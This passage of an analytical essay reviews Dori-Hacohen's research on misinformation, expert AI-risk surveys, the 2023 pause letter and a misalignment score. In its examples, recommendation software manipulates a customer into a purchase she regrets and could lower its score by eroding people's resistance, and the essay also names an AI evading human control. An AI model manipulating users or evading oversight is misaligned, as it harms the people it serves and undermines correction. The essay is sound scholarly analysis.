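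That finding supports the claim that existing AI can change beliefs, and it gives anyone trying to persuade people a reason to tolerate falsehoods. But the researchers paid people to have these conversations. A propagandist would first have to get voters to talk to the chatbot, which is much harder.

### How much harm does misinformation do?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, think that claims in public debate go far beyond the evidence. In their review of behavioural research, most people saw little false or inflammatory content, while a narrow fringe who were strongly motivated to find it saw a lot. They also reject the claims that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure and that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, make a similar case about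 generative AI. They argue that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that demand limits its spread, so making more of it would change little.

The strength of this case depends partly on what counts as misinformation. An article from the Pulitzer Center reports that many researchers consider falsehood too narrow a test, and that misleading content that is not outright false appears to reach the most people. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on how much a story lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine with data on how many Facebook users had seen it. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were persuasive but reached few people. Stories that raised doubts about vaccines but were not flagged reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 46 times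 as much overall.

This finding is the best outside support for Dori-Hacohen's interest in information that can be true and still harmful. It also shows a limit of her lab's work on claim matching, which can only catch a claim that a fact-checker has already examined. The estimate concerns what people said they intended to do, so the effect on actual vaccinations may have been smaller.

Low average exposure is also less reassuring for a pandemic than for an election. Stopping measles requires vaccinating about 95% of a population, so a small minority who refuse can keep an outbreak going, especially if they live near one another. The sceptics found that a fringe sees much of the false content, but in such cases that could still cause serious harm.

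Other researchers reply that the experiments measure the wrong effect. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue that people who spread disinformation increasingly want to create uncertainty and undermine shared truth and trust in institutions. A campaign could do this without persuading anyone of a particular falsehood. Most experiments also change one person's feed while leaving everyone else's alone. They can't measure what happens when politicians and journalists adapt to what a platform rewards, or when trust declines over ten years.

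That is a fair criticism of treating the 2020 results as proof that algorithms are harmless, but it doesn't show that they cause harm. Trust and polarisation have changed for many reasons, and researchers can't observe the United States without social media for comparison. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* goes further than the evidence allows when it describes a breakdown of shared reality in the US and other countries as "arguably driven by" social media and its AI systems.

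There is some evidence that lost trust weakens a society in a crisis. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another more. They estimated that, if the relationship was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust between people might have prevented about 40%. High-trust countries differ from others in many ways, so these figures could be much too high. The study also didn't examine how much of the distrust came from misinformation, let alone from AI.

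The case that misinformation makes war more likely is mostly theoretical. The political scientists Morse and Pratt argue that disordered information deepens divisions within societies, makes foreign interference easier and weakens democracies' advantage in crisis bargaining. One traditional explanation of that advantage is that voters punish leaders who make threats and back down, which makes a democracy's threats more believable. Voters who cannot agree on what happened would be less able to punish such leaders. This reasoning would support a link between social media and nuclear war, which the 2022 diagram omits.

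### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to estimate the harm directly. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk.

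False or misleading information had the fifth-highest expected severity, at 3.44 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If organisations and governments took no additional measures, the experts gave it an average 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.9% to 18.1%). With practical, affordable measures, their estimate fell below 10%. This category covered falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. The survey treated deliberate disinformation separately.

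The category closest to the 2022 argument was pollution of the information ecosystem and "loss of consensus reality". 21.6% of the experts named it as one of their three greatest concerns for the next five years, the same share as for dangerous AI capabilities, although it wasn't among the five most severe risks. 22.1% named disinformation and influence campaigns, and the largest share, 26.8%, named weapons and cyberattacks.

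These numbers show that worry about the information ecosystem is common among people who study AI risk, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the danger. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they rated severity only in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Two of Dori-Hacohen's co-authors, Bucknall and Aidan Kierans, are among the study's many authors, though two people could hardly have changed the averages much.

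A "catastrophe" in the study is also far smaller than an existential catastrophe. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide would qualify. COVID-19 passed the first two thresholds many times over without destroying humanity's long-term potential. The experts were not asked how much false information would add to the danger from a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, and the 2022 argument depends on that number.

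## How has she tried to connect AI ethics with existential risk?

In their 2022 paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also wanted to bring AI ethics and existential risk research together. In the introduction, they call research on the present harms of AI "long overdue and highly merited", but add that it rarely considers existential threats. They ask existential risk researchers, in turn, to look at weaker systems.

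Neither side has to give up its own reasons. Someone who opposes a police facial recognition system because it causes wrongful arrests has a good reason even if the system makes no difference to humanity's long-term future. If such surveillance also makes a permanent dictatorship more likely, people who care mainly about the long term have a reason to oppose it too.

Priorities are harder to agree on. The paper adopts Bostrom's argument about tiny reductions in existential risk. Anyone who ranked projects by that argument alone would give the lowest priority to work on harms that don't affect existential risk, however badly they hurt people now. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't draw that conclusion, and their praise for research on present harms suggests they would reject it. But an AI ethics researcher could reasonably ask what happens to the alliance when money is short and the two aims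 favour different projects.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the paper became part of a public dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk, had signed it by the end of the month, and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. The letter opens by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper as part of that research.

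On 31 March, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Dori-Hacohen "took issue with her work being mentioned". In an early version of the story, which the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld printed, she agreed with some of the letter's points but objected to the way it cited her work. The word "disown" in the later headline therefore overstates her objection.

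She repeated her 2022 argument to Reuters and added that some non-existential risks are "really, really important" but don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that when the institute cites researchers, it claims their support only for the sentence in question, not for the whole letter.

That is a fair account of what a citation means, but the sentence was a poor match for the paper. It concerned systems that rival human intelligence, while the paper's main point was that weaker ones can be dangerous too. The paper also had not "shown" the risk, since it only offered a hypothesis. The proposed remedy was a poor match too, because a pause on training models beyond GPT-4 would have left GPT-4, recommendation algorithms and surveillance systems running. The pause might have slowed the arms race, which was also a concern in the 2022 paper,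 and that would be one reason for her to agree with part of the letter.

The letter also warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda. Dori-Hacohen called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign this, citing reports by the civil society group Common Cause and others that misinformation had risen on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for its data. She said this had directly affected her lab and others that study false information: "We're operating with one hand tied behind our back." Her group's 2017 work on controversy had relied partly on tweets. Without such data, outside researchers would find it much harder to measure a platform's effects on its users, which is evidence the 2022 argument badly needs.

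### A score for misalignment

Qwoted lists "the sociotechnical AI alignment problem" among Dori-Hacohen's research topics. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. "Sociotechnical" means that researchers study the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Dori-Hacohen is the last of four authors on *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024). Much earlier research focused on whether one AI system was aligned with one person, or with humanity as a whole. Since people disagree with one another, the paper examines whom a system is aligned with, and about what.

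They adapted the contention measure from 2017, replacing stances on a topic with goals and letting the population include AI systems as well as people. Each person or system (an "agent") has at most one goal in each "problem area", such as buying groceries. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each pair of agents, multiply the conflict between their goals by how much the two agents care about the area. Conflict runs from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Each agent's concern also runs from 0 to 1, and the formula combines the two by their geometric mean, the square root of one times the other.
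2. Average the results over all pairs to get a misalignment score for the area.
3. Average the scores over all areas.

The geometric mean makes a pair count for nothing if either agent doesn't care at all.

The paper's main example has three agents: a customer, a retailer, and the retailer's recommendation software. Late at night, the software persuades the customer to buy holiday decorations from the clearance section, and the customer later regrets the purchase and returns it. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (concern 0.6), the retailer wants to clear its stock (0.7), and the software's goal is to maximize the value at checkout (1.0).

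| Pair | Conflict | Geometric mean of concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Customer and software | 0.9 | √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and software | 0.3 | √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.84 | 0.25 |

The three results average 0.42. For groceries, where the software saves time by suggesting familiar items, every conflict is 0.1 and the score is 0.09. The overall score is the mean of these two scores, 0.26.

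The separate scores are more useful than the overall one because they show that the same software can serve a customer well in one part of the shop and badly in another. A single verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" would hide this difference. In the example, the retailer and its own software can also be in conflict, because a sale that ends in a refund helps neither the customer nor the shop.

But the researchers chose all these numbers by hand. If they had put the conflict between customer and software at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the household score would have been 0.32. They write that the scores match their intuition, but they also used intuition to choose the inputs. They ran simulations with up to 1,000 agents as well, in which the formula behaved sensibly (for example, misalignment rose as a population divided evenly among a larger number of opposing goals). The simulations contain no data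 about real people or AI systems.

The score also measures only disagreement, so if every agent wanted to release a deadly virus, the population would score 0, or perfect alignment. It can fall just because people care less. If the customer stopped caring about impulse purchases, the household score would fall from 0.42 to 0.08, even though the software behaved the same way. A recommendation system could therefore improve its score by wearing down people's resistance, and critics of social media already worry that algorithms shape what people want.

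For existential risk, the score's biggest omission is power. It counts everyone equally, which is a sensible way to judge whose wishes a system serves but a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. Suppose 1,000 people share a goal, one AI system has a completely opposed goal, and all of them care as much as possible. Only pairs that include the AI are in conflict, so the score is 2/1,001, or about 0.002. The population therefore counts as almost perfectly aligned, even if the AI controls the electricity grid. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out power. They mention that others could give some agents more weight, but advise against it because they want the model to help make AI fairer.

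Averaging over areas can also hide danger. In the paper's second example, a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian, and the areas are eight kinds of traffic incident, from hitting the pedestrian to ignoring a stop sign. If there are as many cars as pedestrians and their goals conflict completely, the published weights give about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians but only about 0.11 overall, because the overall figure averages the incident most likely to kill somebody with seven less serious ones.

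Kierans and colleagues write that their work contributes to the understanding of existential risk from misaligned AI. So far, it mainly offers a way to describe conflicts among many parties. A version suited to catastrophes would need to account for how much each agent can do and how bad the result would be.

### Should the field aim for AGI?

A National Science Foundation programme on fairness in AI, run with Amazon, helped fund the misalignment model. The same grant supported *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a broader attack on how AI researchers set their goals. Dori-Hacohen is the last of its 16 authors and one of its five listed contacts. In Cybernetic Forests' *What's the point of AGI?*, co-author Eryk Salvaggio describes the paper as a consensus view and distinguishes it from the opinions of individual authors.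 The paper is good evidence that she was willing to sign on to its position, but not that she would put every point the same way.

The paper names six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the term as if they agreed on what it meant.
- **Supercharging bad science:** when a goal is vague, it is hard to design a test that could prove a claim wrong.
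- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck determines which goals people pursue, as when they chase top scores on popular benchmarks.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion:** people affected by AI, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

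OpenAI illustrates the first trap. It publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under its agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports that the paper cites, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had built systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other.

The evidence is weaker that talk of AGI makes the other traps worse. One of the examples of exclusion is photo software that was found in 2015 to have labelled Black people as gorillas. Developers can build a product like that without believing in AGI, and giving up the goal of AGI wouldn't fix it.

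Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing those goals. In practice, this could mean spreading computing power across different kinds of research instead of devoting most of it to AGI. If the field still wants one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI and just as disputed, so it fits poorly with their call for specific goals. They hope that democratic deliberation could make it more specific.

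They also consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. They cite a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues to describe progress towards AGI in levels, like the standard levels for self-driving cars, with specific risks attached. They concede that such work may avoid some of the traps, and they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids more. But they give three objections. People usually want AGI as a goal because it offers one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term has also acquired so much cultural meaning that a careful definition won't stop people from using it to demand money and power. Finally, researchers who pursue AGI tend to lose sight of what people need.

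The first part will persuade only people who already accept the recommendations. The second part is better because it would apply even to an excellent definition. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* recounts that in January 2025, at the launch of a data centre project, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. A more precise definition in a research paper would probably not have changed that speech.

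Signing the 2025 paper is consistent with believing that AGI may be dangerous. That paper is about what researchers should aim for, while the 2022 paper is partly about what could go wrong if somebody builds an AGI anyway. Anyone who fears an arms race towards AGI has an extra reason to want the field to choose other goals.

The two are still in some tension. The 2022 diagram lists "unaligned AGI" as a source of risk, but if the term is too vague to guide research, it is also a poor label for a danger. The 2025 paper warns that people project dystopias as well as utopias onto AGI, a criticism that applies to existential risk researchers too. The obvious solution is to name the dangerous ability, such as evading human control, instead of AGI. But the 2025 paper does little to build on the earlier argument, citing Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen only in a footnote about the climate impact of large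 AI projects.

The paper never claims that AGI is impossible or far away, so the large gains in AI capability since it appeared don't refute it. Its complaint that vague ideas of generality lead to bad engineering looks weaker now, because the most capable systems of 2026 are general-purpose models whose makers never agreed on what "general" meant. Its call for specific goals holds up better. Anthropic could design safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 around particular tasks without deciding whether the model was an AGI. But stronger systems make it more urgent to ask what to do if a company builds one that people can't control, and the paper barely addresses that question.

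### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the AGI paper, was another critic of the pause letter in 2023. She told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models, which the letter had cited, warned against the distraction of "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted to hold the companies that build AI responsible for what it does.

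They argue that attention is limited, so a politician who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software, and that a company can look responsible by worrying about the distant future while its current products hurt people. Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, defended planning for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

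Neither side gave Reuters any figures on where money or political attention goes, and the episode offers some evidence for each. The letter attracted thousands of signatures and made a hypothetical future system the main subject of debate. But it also warned about propaganda, and the controversy gave Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen a chance to tell Reuters about present harms.

Surveys of experts give some reason to doubt that concern about one kind of AI risk displaces concern about another. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, covers dangers from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years on current trends. But they were working through a prepared list, and a legislature with time to pass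 only one AI law faces a harder choice.

The argument that AGI distracts from present harms is stronger when it is about the pursuit of AGI than about the fear of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that AGI projects need enormous computing power, which gives the few large companies that have it great influence over research goals. But people who want to build AGI and people who fear it often want opposite things. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop, so the laboratories' spending on larger models isn't evidence that fear of catastrophe takes resources away from present harms.

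Dori-Hacohen's position in 2023 was between the two sides of the quarrel. She complained that existential risks got more attention than other serious risks, but she didn't call them a fantasy, and her own paper was about them. Aidan Kierans, the doctoral student who led the work on the misalignment model, combines the two concerns in a similar way. He told The Daily Campus in *Artificial Intelligence poses novel social threats, researchers prepare for the worst* (2024) that isolated people could theoretically make bioweapons "in their garage", but that misinformation was the most likely danger. He also founded a student group at the University of Connecticut that offers fellowships in AI safety.

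If the 2022 argument is right, some measures would serve both causes, and the charge of distraction wouldn't apply to them. Others would still compete for money and attention. A pause on training larger models wouldn't help someone a biased hiring tool has already rejected, and correcting a medical school's lecture notes would hardly affect the chance of nuclear war. Affordable access to platform data is a better candidate for cooperation, because researchers need it to document how feeds affect people now and to estimate how much those effects would matter in a crisis.
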